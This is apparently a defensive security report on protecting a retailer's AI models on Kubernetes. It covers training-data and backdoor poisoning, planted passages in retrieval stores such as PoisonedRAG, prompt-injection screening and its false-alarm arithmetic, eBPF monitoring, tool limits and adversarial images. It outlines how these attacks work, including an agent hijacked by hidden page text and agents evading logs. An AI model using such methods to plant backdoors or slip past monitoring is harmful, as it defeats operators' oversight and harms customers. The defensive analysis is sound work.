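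The retailer can record where every training example came from, which account supplied it, when it arrived and which programs changed it. It can then reject data of unknown origin and limit how many examples one account contributes. If an account turns out to be fraudulent, the retailer can remove everything that account sent and retrain the model. But an accurate origin record can still describe a hostile source, and an attacker can get around the per-account limit by spreading uploads over many accounts.

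A signed snapshot is a fixed copy of a dataset with a signed list of file hashes, like the one that protects a model. The training job checks the files against the list before it starts, so it detects any change since the snapshot, including one by an intruder who avoided the access log. The retailer can also return to an earlier snapshot if it discovers poison later. Like a model's signature, a snapshot doesn't protect against poison added before signing.

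Hashes matter most for public datasets that are only lists of web addresses, because an attacker may replace the content at those addresses. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images) for around $60. If the publisher includes a hash of each image, the downloader can reject any image that has changed, although it will also reject images that a website has merely resized.

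### Screening for unusual examples

Statistical screening looks for examples that differ from the rest. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examine how each example would change the model during fine-tuning. This change is a large table of numbers, the gradient, which mathematicians can split into separate directions with strengths σ₁ to σₖ. Dividing each strength by their sum gives shares p₁ to pₖ, and the score is

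H = −(Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log k

The score is close to 0 if one direction dominates and close to 1 if the strengths are about equal. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples score higher, which they attribute to the model having to learn both the normal task and the response to the trigger from each one. The filter discards every example above a threshold, normally set from the distribution of scores.

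In the main tests, a tenth of the examples were poisoned. The filter caught all of them, and the backdoor then failed every time. On one of the four datasets, the reported scores imply that only 54 to 58% of the discarded examples were really poisoned, so the filter also threw away 8 to 10% of the harmless ones. That would be too many false alarms if an analyst had to review each one, but the retailer can probably do without a tenth of its old support conversations. The fine-tuned models' accuracy on that dataset changed by less than two percentage points.

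The tests covered datasets in which 1 to 90% of examples were poisoned, whereas 250 in 100,000 is 0.25%. The attacks were also fairly crude, because they all added a malicious link to the answer. Screening does worse when poisoned examples look like ordinary ones. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged each example. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half.

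Draganov and colleagues applied 11 defences to the data itself. Word counts and a judging model each caught every example of a crude backdoor triggered by an odd word. Neither method caught more than 6% of the subtle attack's examples, even when the researchers gave the judging model an exact description of how the attack worked. Rewriting every answer with another model didn't reliably stop the subtle attack either.

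These results are less discouraging for the retailer than they seem. In the main tests, every example was poisoned, so a method that looks for a poisoned minority had no clean majority to compare it with. This is more like buying a whole dataset from a dishonest supplier than receiving a few bad uploads. The attack also depends on the share of poisoned examples, so a customer who contributes a tiny part of the data should have much less influence. For a purchased dataset, the retailer needs reasons to trust the supplier, because screening may miss the poisoning.

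Rewriting works better against some other kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks, the kind in the 250-document study, but kept about two thirds of planted false claims. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for collections of images with text that suppressed a range of attacks in tests with 19 configurations. Its stated limits include attackers who adapt to it and false alarms on completely clean data.

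### Comparing and testing trained models

The retailer could also train a second model on data it trusts and compare the two. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, did this with pairs of language models that differed only in whether their data was poisoned. They measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, for different poisoned shares ε, and found that it approximately followed

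Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Comparison can therefore reveal poison that makes a model worse in general. But the rise shrinks with the poisoned share, and the researchers deliberately used larger shares than studies of backdoors do. They didn't test whether comparison can find a backdoor.

Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that testing usually can't reveal poisoning if the test inputs lack the trigger. Their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned models never produced the attacker's command in response to ordinary requests for commands.

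Behavioural tests on examples held out of training have the same weakness. They catch a classifier that has become worse overall, or one that makes mistakes on a product the tests include.

Questions aimed at a suspected behaviour can work better. When Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their preferences, a judging model flagged a problem in every test of the simple version of the attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model, a high false-positive rate. The questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

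However, an attacker eventually has to use the trigger in a claim, which gives the retailer a chance to detect it. The retailer could train a small, trusted classifier only on photographs of goods that staff have inspected, and run it alongside the main one on real claims. If the main classifier reports damage and the trusted one doesn't, a person reviews the claim. The trusted classifier would make more mistakes because it has less training data, so many disagreements would be false alarms. To limit the work, staff could review only disagreements over expensive refunds.

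### Poisoned documents behind the chat model

An attacker can poison the chat model's document store without training the model, because the model looks up passages there before each answer. A false passage can affect answers from the moment the retailer indexes it until staff delete it. Some planted documents contain hidden instructions, so the retailer needs to screen prompts and responses. Others only state something false and look like any other document.

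The best-known attack of this kind is PoisonedRAG. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) explains that each planted passage must rank among the top search results for a chosen question and lead the model to the attacker's answer. With five passages per question, the attack has succeeded more than 90% of the time. The usual test collections are large, with 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages (*Divide and Doubt*, 2026). In a separate reproduction, however, the success rate fell as the store grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. A likely explanation is that the number of genuine passages closely matching the question matters more than the size of the store.

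Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested the attack on 100 questions, giving a language model five passages for each. With one planted passage per question, 60 answers contained the attacker's false claim, and with five, 96 did. These counts include answers that mention the claim only to reject it. A second model classified 35 of the 100 answers from the one-passage test as endorsing the claim.

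Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, describe a defence that relies on the similarity of planted passages, which all have to support the same false answer. It works between the search and the answer:

1. It retrieves ten passages instead of five and removes near-duplicates.
2. It groups passages with similar meanings, using a distance limit that it calculates for each question.
3. It gives every group of three or more passages a suspicion score, and removes the group with the highest score.

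The score is r × log(m + 1) / σ, where r measures how closely the group matches the question, m is the number of passages in it, and σ is their average distance from the group's centre. The formula adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid division by zero. For example, five planted passages with r = 0.8 and σ = 0.2 score about 7.2, while three genuine passages with r = 0.7 and σ = 0.4 score about 2.4, so the filter would remove the planted group.

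The table shows the results for PoisonedRAG with five planted passages per question. The attack success rates are averages over six language models.

| Question set | Attacks that still succeeded | Planted passages removed | Genuine passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 4.0% | 100% | 3% |
| Natural Questions | 0.8% | 100% | 6% |
| MS MARCO | 8.0% | 95% | 10% |

These are good results, but GuardRAG's filter never removes a group of fewer than three passages. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes an attack that remains effective with two planted passages among ten. The attack wasn't tested against GuardRAG, but if the two passages formed their own group, the filter wouldn't remove them. A detector based on search scores has the opposite weakness. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, it stopped 59 of 60 otherwise successful attacks with one planted passage but none with five, when most of what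 the model read was poisoned. It would make sense to test the two methods together.

The filter may also remove genuine passages from product manuals. It has no minimum score for removal, so if the only large group consists of genuine passages, it removes those. Several manuals for similar lamps may give nearly the same advice about bulbs, and the filter could discard the passages a customer needs. The distance limit in step 2 is meant to prevent this, but Jiao and colleagues tested it on general questions. The retailer should measure how often the filter removes correct passages from its own manuals before turning the filter on.

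A simpler protection is to record the supplier of each passage and restrict searches by supplier. If a customer asks about one supplier's lamp, the search can use only that supplier's manuals and the retailer's own documents, so no other supplier can influence the answer. For general questions, the retailer can limit each supplier to one or two of the five passages. A supplier could still make false claims about its own products, so someone who knows those products should review safety instructions before the retailer indexes them.

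## Recording and screening prompts and responses

Document filters won't remove every planted instruction, and some attacks arrive in a customer's own message. If the chat model gives dangerous advice about a lamp, the retailer's current tools can't show what the customer asked, which manual the model read or how it answered. The retailer needs a record of this text to investigate, and it can prevent another case only by checking the text before anyone acts on it. Recording and checking both require a point in the cluster where software can read the text unencrypted.

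### Where software can read a request

A chat question goes from the customer's browser to the web front end, which searches the document store and sends the question and the passages it found to the inference engine. The retailer could put an AI gateway between the front end and the engine, add a service mesh, or do both.

The front end has the most context because it handles the customer's account, the original question and the search results. Developers record these by adding instrumentation, code that emits telemetry. The open-source project OpenTelemetry sets common formats for this telemetry. Its *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that engineers have to find suitable points to instrument in each AI framework, map the framework's operations to standard fields, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes.

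Application records cover only what the framework reports. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent can escape these records with a single shell command. Sysdig, a security company, says early data from its product shows about seven processes in the kernel for every action an agent logs (Help Net Security, *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, 2026). An intruder who takes over the application can also turn off its recording.

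A gateway can record or refuse requests from many applications in one place, but only if they are sent through it. Harness (2026), which sells screening for Kong's AI gateway, promises an inventory of every AI asset "routed through" that gateway. A program that contacts the engine directly, or calls an outside provider with its own key, will not appear in that inventory. The retailer can close the direct route with a network policy that lets only the gateway reach the model pods. For outside providers, *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) suggests a runtime rule that raises an alert when a process looks up a language model's address and then starts a shell. The gateway also holds keys, which is why attackers targeted LiteLLM.

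Service-mesh proxies decrypt traffic, so they could read prompts, but their ordinary logs contain only the calling service, path, size and time. They identify the caller as the web front end rather than the customer. Reading the prompts requires an extra filter in the proxy, and pods outside the mesh bypass that filter.

Some network tools look for clues about prompts in encrypted traffic without decrypting it. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites research that used the lengths of encrypted messages to infer the topic of 53% of a chat assistant's responses and reconstruct 27% of them. Such methods give only probable answers, need a trained model for each provider and can't identify the user.

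The inference engine receives every request to its copy of the model, including those that bypass the gateway. It can record the final prompt, after the template has wrapped each message, along with exact token counts and processing times. However, the engine cannot tell customers apart unless the front end passes on an account name.

The retailer can check the gateway's request count against the engine's. If the engine answered 500,200 requests in a day and the gateway logged 500,000, then 200 requests bypassed the gateway or the gateway lost their records.

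### Probes on the encryption library

Programs usually leave encryption to a shared library such as OpenSSL. They pass text to a function called SSL_write, which encrypts and sends it, and get decrypted text back from SSL_read. An eBPF program attached to these two functions can copy the text without any change to the application.

AgentSight records an AI agent's prompts and responses, along with the processes, files and connections on the machine. It links the two sets of records in three ways. It follows the processes that the agent starts, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response, and matches details such as file names in the response with those in system calls. A second language model then analyzes the combined record. In one test, hidden text on a web page made a coding agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into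 37, and the second model identified the attack. Zheng and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate.

Researchers measured how much longer three coding tasks took with AgentSight running. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on their own tasks and also tested their own tool.

| Task | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
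|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's average slowdown is 2.9% in both tests, but each figure comes from only three or five runs. In one configuration, AgentLoupe finished the compiling task 0.1% faster than with no monitoring at all, so the smallest differences are probably noise. Both teams also tested a single coding agent, which spends much of its time waiting for a remote model. An inference engine that handles many customers at once might slow down by a different amount.

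AgentLoupe's extra overhead comes from tracing delayed effects. If a hijacked agent writes a script and schedules it to run an hour later, the system's scheduler starts the script, so AgentSight can't connect it to the agent. AgentLoupe attaches an identifier for the original model request to every file the agent writes, and passes it to any process that later opens the file. This worked in two case studies, but Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often the identifiers spread to unrelated activity or miss a real connection.

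Several things can stop these probes from working:

- Some programs have the encryption library built in, which makes its functions harder to find. According to Pixie, an open-source monitoring tool, this is almost always the case with BoringSSL, an alternative to OpenSSL.
- Programs in some languages need separate treatment. Coroot's *Instrumenting Rust TLS with eBPF* describes a special probe for a library common in Rust programs, and groundcover, a monitoring company, warns that probes on a function's return are unsafe in Go programs.
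- Long inputs may not fit. AgentLoupe copies at most about 128 KB of each piece of text, so it would cut off a 2 MB photograph sent as one piece. It marks such records as truncated, and a detection rule should treat them as incomplete rather than harmless.

At the retailer, a probe on the encryption library may not record anything at all. Engines such as vLLM accept unencrypted requests by default, and in a service mesh the proxies do the encryption. In both cases the engine never calls the library, so the tool would have to read the engine's ordinary network calls instead.

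OpenTelemetry (2026) announced the first stable version of its own eBPF tool on 30 October. OpenTelemetry says the tool supports several commercial providers, gateways that use OpenAI's request format, and searches of document stores. It needs administrator rights or similar permissions, and Linux kernel 5.8 or later, with some exceptions for Red Hat systems. An intruder who took over the tool might be able to read text from many applications on the machine, so the retailer should protect the tool as carefully as the gateway.

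| Place | What it can record | What bypasses it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Customer, question, search results, answer | Actions outside the framework | Framework updates, or an intruder in the application |
| AI gateway | Prompts, answers and the calling application | Direct calls to the engine or an outside provider | Unsupported request formats, or an intruder in the gateway |
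| Service-mesh proxy | Calling service, size and timing; text with an extra filter | Pods outside the mesh | Applications that encrypt the text themselves |
| Inference engine | Final prompt, answer, token counts, timing | Calls to other models | An intruder in the engine |
| eBPF probe | Text before encryption and after decryption; processes and files | Traffic that the program doesn't encrypt itself | An unsupported library, language or kernel |

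For the retailer, the best combination is probably a gateway that records and screens prompts and responses, an account identifier added by the front end, and the engine's count as a check. An eBPF tool makes more sense for software the retailer can't modify or for agents that run commands.

### What a useful record contains

OpenTelemetry stores each operation as a span, a record with a start time, an end time and named fields. Spans from one customer request share an identifier, so an investigator can follow the request from the front end to the document search and the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the field names for AI systems. In the table, "opt-in" means software should leave the field empty unless the operator turns it on.

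| What to record | Why the retailer needs it | What OpenTelemetry provides |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | To find other requests by the same customer | A conversation identifier if available, but no AI field for the customer's account |
| Model version and hash | To establish which weights produced the answer | The model's name, but no hash |
| Input | To see what the customer asked and which hidden instructions applied | Messages and system instructions, opt-in |
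| Retrieved documents | To find the manual that caused a bad answer | Document identifiers and relevance scores, opt-in |
| Output | To establish what the customer read | Messages, opt-in |
| Tool calls | To see what the model tried to do | The tool's name by default; its arguments and result, opt-in |
| Token counts | To detect inputs that waste computation | Input and output tokens, by default |
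| Timing | To put events in order and find slow requests | Start and end times of every span |

The retailer has to add the missing fields. A model's name stays the same if an intruder replaces the weights, so the record should include the hash that the retailer checked when the pod started. Suppliers can replace a manual without changing its identifier, and a hash of each passage would show which version the model received. The record should also include any screening results.

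These field names may still change. OpenTelemetry reached CNCF's highest level of maturity in May, according to *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026), but its AI conventions are at an earlier stage, called "Development". Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to them in five successive releases, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. In June, the project moved them to a separate repository, which had no official release by 21 August, according to Wang (2026).

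A detection rule that uses an old field name will silently stop matching after an update changes that name. OpenTelemetry asks existing software to keep the older names until the operator opts in to the new ones, so two programs in the same cluster may use different names for the same field. The retailer should pin the version it uses, convert records from other versions as they arrive, and send a harmless test request after each update to check that the alert still works.

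Work on gateways is also unfinished. Kubernetes has an extension for inference traffic that chooses which model pod receives each request, but it makes that choice without judging the prompt. Kyverno graduated in March, and its planned releases will extend its policies to AI gateways and to gateways for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for models to call tools, according to CNCF's *Kyverno reaches graduation after demonstrating broad enterprise adoption* (2026). For now, a policy written for one company's gateway may need rewriting for another's.

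### Storage and privacy

OpenTelemetry makes recording prompts and answers opt-in because they take up a lot of space, may fall under privacy law and often need stricter access rules than other telemetry. Similarly, the eBPF agent from New Relic, a monitoring company, records the model, token counts and errors, but captures the text only with a separate setting. A buyer who has installed an AI monitoring tool should therefore check whether it is recording text.

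Suppose half of the retailer's million daily requests are 2 MB photographs, and the other half are chat requests with 20 KB of text each, including retrieved passages. Copying everything into the log would use 1 TB of storage a day for photographs and 10 GB for chat. The retailer already keeps the photographs with the refund claims, so it only needs to log each photograph's location and hash. The chat text is small enough to keep in full for a short time, since thirty days of it would use 300 GB.

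Random sampling would save space, but it suits performance monitoring better than security. If the retailer kept 1% of chat requests and received 100 hostile ones in a day, it would record one of those on average. Keeping all the text for a few weeks, and only flagged conversations for longer, makes more sense.

Privacy is the harder problem. Customers type addresses, order numbers and sometimes medical details into chat windows, and the log collects them in one place. An attacker who can't get old conversations out of the model might steal the log instead. The retailer can reduce the harm by storing the text of conversations separately from the rest of the telemetry. OpenTelemetry's Python tools include a hook for this, according to NewReleases' *opentelemetry-util-genai 0.1b0*. Operations staff could then see how long a request took without seeing what the customer wrote, and investigators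 could open the text only for a specific case.

Software can also remove names and card numbers before storage, though it will miss some and may delete evidence. The retailer can replace each account name with a code calculated with a secret key. The code still links requests from the same customer, but staff without the key can't turn it back into a name.

### How screening works

A screening classifier is a model, usually a small one, that scores how likely a piece of text is to be an attack. Its developers train it on examples of hostile and harmless text. The operator sets a threshold, and the gateway blocks or flags anything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

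At the retailer's gateway, screening would follow these steps:

1. The gateway checks the customer's message.
2. It checks each retrieved passage separately, so that a planted instruction doesn't get lost in a long prompt.
3. The model writes its answer, and the gateway checks it for private data, hidden instructions and forbidden advice.
4. If the model asks to use a tool, the gateway checks the request before the tool runs.

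Some checks don't need a classifier. For example, pattern matching can find card numbers, and a plain text search can find an exact copy of the system prompt in a response.

Meta's model card for Llama Prompt Guard 2, an open classifier released in 2025, reports that the larger version caught 97.5% of attacks in Meta's own English test, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It took 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens, a few hundred words, on a data-centre GPU. The smaller version took 19 milliseconds and caught 88.7% at the same false-positive rate.

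In the same year, Anthropic published results for Constitutional Classifiers, a system that needs more computation and checks both prompts and answers. It reduced the success rate of a set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. Both sets of figures come from the developers' own tests, which used different attacks, so they don't show which system is better. Attackers have repeatedly defeated published defences by adapting to them, so detection rates on a fixed set of attacks are likely to overstate how well a defence works.

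Long prompts make false alarms more common. A question with five retrieved passages might give the classifier six pieces of text. If each piece independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the whole request has a 5.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of at least one. Checking the pieces one after another would also take about half a second with the larger version of Meta's classifier.

The retailer can avoid most of this by screening each manual once, before indexing it. If the manuals contain 50,000 passages, a 1% false-positive rate means 500 passages for staff to review at the start and a few more with each new manual. When the retailer updates its classifier, it should screen the whole collection again.

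The gateway can hide some of the remaining delay by sending the prompt to the model immediately and holding the answer until the check finishes. This wastes some computation on prompts it later blocks, and tools must still wait for the result of the check. Checking answers is harder because chat models normally display text as they generate it. The gateway can hold the whole answer, which makes customers wait, or check it in short sections, which means a customer may read the beginning of an answer before the gateway stops it.

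### A commercial product

CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Detects Threats at the Prompt Layer in Kubernetes AI Applications* describes a product that reads prompts without a gateway. A container sensor captures requests and responses in OpenAI's format, and CrowdStrike's software analyses them for prompt injection, leaked data and breaches of company policy. Alerts appear in the same console as alerts about containers and user accounts, which could help staff connect a suspicious prompt with later events. Customers need licences for two CrowdStrike products.

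A buyer can easily check whether the sensor captures the right traffic, by sending a few requests and looking for them in the console. The company's other claims are harder to assess:

| Claim | What a buyer still needs to find out |
|---|---|
| It identifies malicious intent in prompts | CrowdStrike gives no detection or false-positive rate |
| It adds no delay | CrowdStrike gives no measurements, and doesn't explain whether a prompt waits for the result |
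| Proxies can't reliably identify malicious prompts | CrowdStrike gives no comparison, and a gateway can pass the same text to the same kind of classifier |

The question about delay matters most. If the analysis runs alongside the request, customers won't notice it, but the model may answer before the alert appears. The blocking that CrowdStrike describes applies to later activity, such as an attempt to escape from a container. An alert that appears after the customer has read the answer would be of limited use for the retailer's chat model, where the answer itself may be the harm.

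### Why rare attacks cause mostly false alarms

Suppose the chat model receives one million requests in a day and 100 of them are hostile. The classifier detects 95% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1%, which is in line with the better published figures.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

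Only 95 of about 10,100 alerts are real, or roughly one in 106. In general, if a share π of requests is hostile, the detection rate is t and the false-positive rate is f, the share of alerts that are real is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

When attacks are rare, the share of alerts that are real depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Perfect detection would add only five real alerts to the 95. For half of the alerts to be real, the retailer would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0095%, or one false alarm in 10,500 harmless requests. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.01%, the retailer would have to test it on about 30,000 harmless requests without a false alarm. Those requests should come from the retailer's own customers, who may well write "ignore my last message" for innocent reasons.

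If the gateway blocked every flagged request, it would refuse about 10,000 harmless requests a day to stop 95 attacks. Having staff review the alerts wouldn't work either, because at two minutes per alert it would take 336 hours a day, the work of 42 people.

Checking flagged requests with a second classifier can help, but it helps less if both classifiers make the same mistakes, as those trained on similar examples tend to do. If the second classifier were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, about 90 real alerts and 100 false ones would remain. If it instead wrongly confirmed a fifth of the first one's false alarms, 2,000 false alerts would remain, and only about 4% of all remaining alerts would be real.

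Screening works better when a false alarm does little harm. The gateway could let the model answer a flagged request without access to tools or customer data, instead of refusing it. Most customers with harmless requests would still get a useful answer. Staff would review only accounts with several flagged requests, which would let them see patterns across many queries. These patterns also matter for detecting model extraction.

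It also helps to concentrate on requests that could do serious damage. Suppose the chat model could issue refunds, and 10,000 of the day's requests, including all 100 hostile ones, led it to try. If the gateway held a refund only when the classifier flagged the request, staff would have 95 real attacks and 99 false alarms to review, which would take less than seven hours. All ordinary questions would still be answered.

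### Limiting what the model can do

Five of the 100 attacks still get through, and an attacker who has adapted to the classifier may do much better. The damage depends on the model's permissions. If each successful attack could obtain a $500 refund, five would cost $2,500 a day. If the refund service refused any automatic refund above $20, they would cost at most $100, provided that each attack produced only one refund. The limit applies to every attack, including new kinds, because it doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. The refund service has to enforce it, since an attacker could override an instruction in the prompt telling the model not to exceed $20.

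Similar limits can apply to the programs and connections that a model uses. CNCF's *Extending Kubernetes policy enforcement to runtime security for AI workloads* (2026), a blog post from 15 October, is about extending policy from admission to running workloads. It opens with the same sentences as *Introducing Nirmata Runtime for Kyverno*, an August announcement by Bugwadia (2026), the head of Nirmata, which created Kyverno. In the announcement, Bugwadia argues that an admission policy can check an agent's configuration but can't review a decision the agent hasn't made yet.

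Nirmata's product attaches eBPF programs to the kernel functions that start programs, open files and send traffic. It can block these actions before they happen, whereas runtime detection tools normally raise an alert afterwards.

| Activity | What a policy can do | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a program | Block it by file path | Allow only the programs its tools need |
| Opening a file | Block it by file path | Block files that hold cloud or Kubernetes credentials |
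| Connecting to an address | Block it by destination | Allow only the AI gateway and the cluster's name service |
| Using a network protocol | Block it, whatever port the traffic uses | Allow only encrypted traffic and name lookups |
| Looking up a name | Report it only | Reveal an attempt to find an unapproved AI provider |

Bugwadia's main example combines the middle three rows, so an agent can reach models only through the gateway. This closes one recording gap, because the agent can no longer call another provider without the gateway recording it. Policies start in a monitoring mode that reports what they would have blocked, so a team can find mistakes before they interrupt the service.

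This is a vendor's description of its own product, without test results. The reasoning is sound for an intruder confined to a container, but an intruder who gains control of the kernel could remove the restrictions. Blocking files also requires a security feature that isn't active on every node. The product reports name lookups but doesn't block them, so a hijacked program might still leak small amounts of data through them.

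Kubewarden, another policy engine for Kubernetes, is moving in the same direction. *Kubewarden is expanding into runtime security* (Čermák and Krug, 2026) describes a tool that, like ARMO's, learns which programs a container normally runs and later blocks all others. Between the two phases, it only reports violations. Learning the list saves work, but someone should review it, because a program that an intruder ran during the learning phase could be approved. The list also offers little protection if the chat model's tools need Python, because it has to allow Python and the policy won't distinguish a genuine script from a malicious one.

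Gateways can restrict tools by name instead of by program. Tigera, the company behind Calico, sells a gateway that blocks every call to a model, tool or other agent unless a policy allows it, and can send risky calls to a person for approval, according to Help Net Security's *Tigera introduces unified control plane for Kubernetes-based AI agent security* (2026). Sysdig's product can also hold an action until a user approves it. These are the companies' own claims, but blocking everything that isn't on a list is an old, well-understood method. A customer can test it by trying a forbidden call.

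A model can still misuse a tool it is permitted to use. A refund to a dishonest customer uses the same program, connection and tool name as a refund to an honest one, so the service behind each tool needs its own checks. For example, when the chat model looks up an order for a customer, the order system should apply that customer's permissions so that a hijacked model can't read anyone else's orders.

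The retailer's current chat model has no tools, but links and images in its answers can still leak data. The front end can prevent this by removing any that point outside the retailer's own websites.

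## Detecting adversarial inputs and model extraction

Screening text does not protect the retailer's image classifier. It also checks each message separately, so it can miss someone who copies the chat model by asking thousands of ordinary questions. Researchers have built detectors for adversarial images and for model extraction but have tested few of them inside Kubernetes.

### Automatic retraining in Kubernetes

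An experiment from May 2026 is an exception. Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps*, used Kubeflow, an open-source platform for training and deploying models on Kubernetes, to detect an attack and retrain the model automatically. It works in four steps:

1. Kubeflow starts a temporary pod that trains a classifier on trusted data. The pod saves the model and its accuracy on clean images to a storage volume.
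2. An insider with permission to start pods copies the model from that volume, uses it to alter images, and feeds them to the deployed model.
3. The serving pod compares its accuracy on incoming images with the saved figure. If accuracy has fallen by more than 5%, the pod calls for a defence.
4. Kubeflow starts another temporary pod, which retrains the model on altered images.

The insider uses the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack described earlier. It makes each pixel lighter or darker by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the model's loss.

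The defence is adversarial training, which looks for parameters that work well even on the worst allowed alteration of each image:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here f(x + δ; θ) is the output of a model with parameters θ for an image x altered by δ, y is the correct label, and L is the loss. The alteration can change each pixel by at most a fixed defence budget. To find a harmful δ, the training program takes 20 small steps in the direction that raises the loss and trims any change that exceeds the budget. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image.

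The table shows accuracy when the defence budget equals the size of the attack. "Transferred" attacks use images computed on the old model, as an attacker unaware of the retraining would.

| Change per pixel (ε) | Old model, attacked | New model, transferred attack | New model, attack computed on it | New model, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 64.36% | 94.56% | 92.42% | 99.18% |
| 0.20 | 48.36% | 92.86% | 88.57% | 98.96% |
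| 0.25 | 33.43% | 89.40% | 83.27% | 98.83% |

At the largest change, accuracy fell to 33.43%. It recovered to 89.40% against transferred attacks and to 83.27% against attacks computed on the new model. Bouras and colleagues conclude that the budget should match or slightly exceed the attack. A defender won't know the attacker's ε in advance, but in their tests a budget 0.05 too small lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points.

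### Why the trigger would rarely fire

To measure accuracy, the serving pod needs the correct label for each incoming image, and Bouras and colleagues don't explain where these labels would come from. If the retailer already knew which photographs showed damaged goods, it wouldn't need a classifier. Inspecting refunded goods, as suggested earlier, would supply some labels, but only after the retailer had paid the refunds. If the classifier is normally 95% accurate, a random check of 300 photographs has a sampling error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a fall of 5 points would usually stand out.

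Accuracy is also an average over many images. If the retailer receives 500,000 photographs a day, one successful fraud lowers that day's accuracy by 0.0002 percentage points. It would take about 25,000 such photographs a day to lower accuracy by 5 points. The trigger is therefore better suited to detecting an attacker who wants to make the model useless than a dishonest customer who wants one refund.

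Accuracy can also fall for harmless reasons, such as a new product range that the classifier wasn't trained on. Adversarial training wouldn't fix that and would occupy a GPU. Bouras and colleagues report neither a false-alarm rate nor the retraining time.

Their attacker is an insider who copies the model file, which a runtime detection tool can already catch with an extra rule.

The images were small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and a change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. Much smaller changes can fool a classifier of colour photographs, and adversarial training usually reduces accuracy more on those photographs. The experiment used only the one-step attack, and an attacker who repeats the step many times would probably push accuracy below 83.27%. Even at 83.27%, an attacker with six independent attempts would have a two-in-three chance of getting at least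 one wrong answer.

Adversarial training doesn't need a trigger, though. The retailer already retrains its classifier every month and could include altered photographs each time. It could then compare that classifier with one trained the ordinary way, testing both on clean photographs, before choosing which to deploy. This would make adversarial photographs harder to produce, including those that detectors miss.

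### Judging one photograph at a time

Some detectors examine each input separately and need no correct labels. One kind compares the input with the training data, often with an autoencoder, a model trained to compress and rebuild normal photographs. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar photographs badly, so the detector flags any photograph that differs from its rebuilt version by more than a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator supplies a batch of photographs and decides what percentage of them to treat as normal.

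Detectors that compare inputs with the training data can miss an adversarial photograph of a lamp because it still looks like a photograph of a lamp. The attacker deliberately keeps the change small, so the photograph may be closer to the training data than a harmless one taken in a dark hallway. These detectors are better at finding broken uploads or pictures of things the retailer doesn't sell.

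Another kind compares the model's answers for the original photograph and a cleaned copy. The cleaning may blur the picture slightly, reduce the number of colours or pass it through an autoencoder. An adversarial alteration is often fragile, so cleaning can destroy its effect while leaving the lamp recognisable. If g(x) is the cleaned copy and f_c is the probability the model gives to class c, a simple score is

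s(x) = Σ_c |f_c(x) − f_c(g(x))|

Suppose the classifier gives the altered photograph a 90% chance of showing damage and its cleaned copy 20%. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. A photograph of a lamp that is really broken might go from 90% to 85%, which gives a score of 0.1.

This method runs the classifier at least twice per photograph. It also has trouble with fine damage, because blurring can remove a hairline crack as well as an adversarial alteration. An attacker who knows the cleaning method can look for an alteration that survives it. The retailer should therefore test detection against attacks designed to evade the detector, as well as on a standard set of altered images.

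A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 5,000 photographs a day, and because attacks are rare, most of the alerts staff review would again be false alarms. The retailer can limit the work by applying the detector only to expensive claims. Neither kind of detector will catch a customer who sends an unaltered photograph of somebody else's broken lamp.

### Looking for near-duplicates among past queries

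An attacker with only query access has to experiment, and the experiments resemble one another. Query-history detectors store a compact description of each past query and look for new queries that are almost the same. The best-known example is Blacklight. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, describe how it makes a fingerprint of each image:

1. It rounds every pixel value to a coarse scale, which removes very small changes.
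2. It lays the values out in one long row and moves a window of 20 values along it, one position at a time. Larger images use a window of 50.
3. It combines the contents of each window with a secret random value, called a salt, and calculates a hash.
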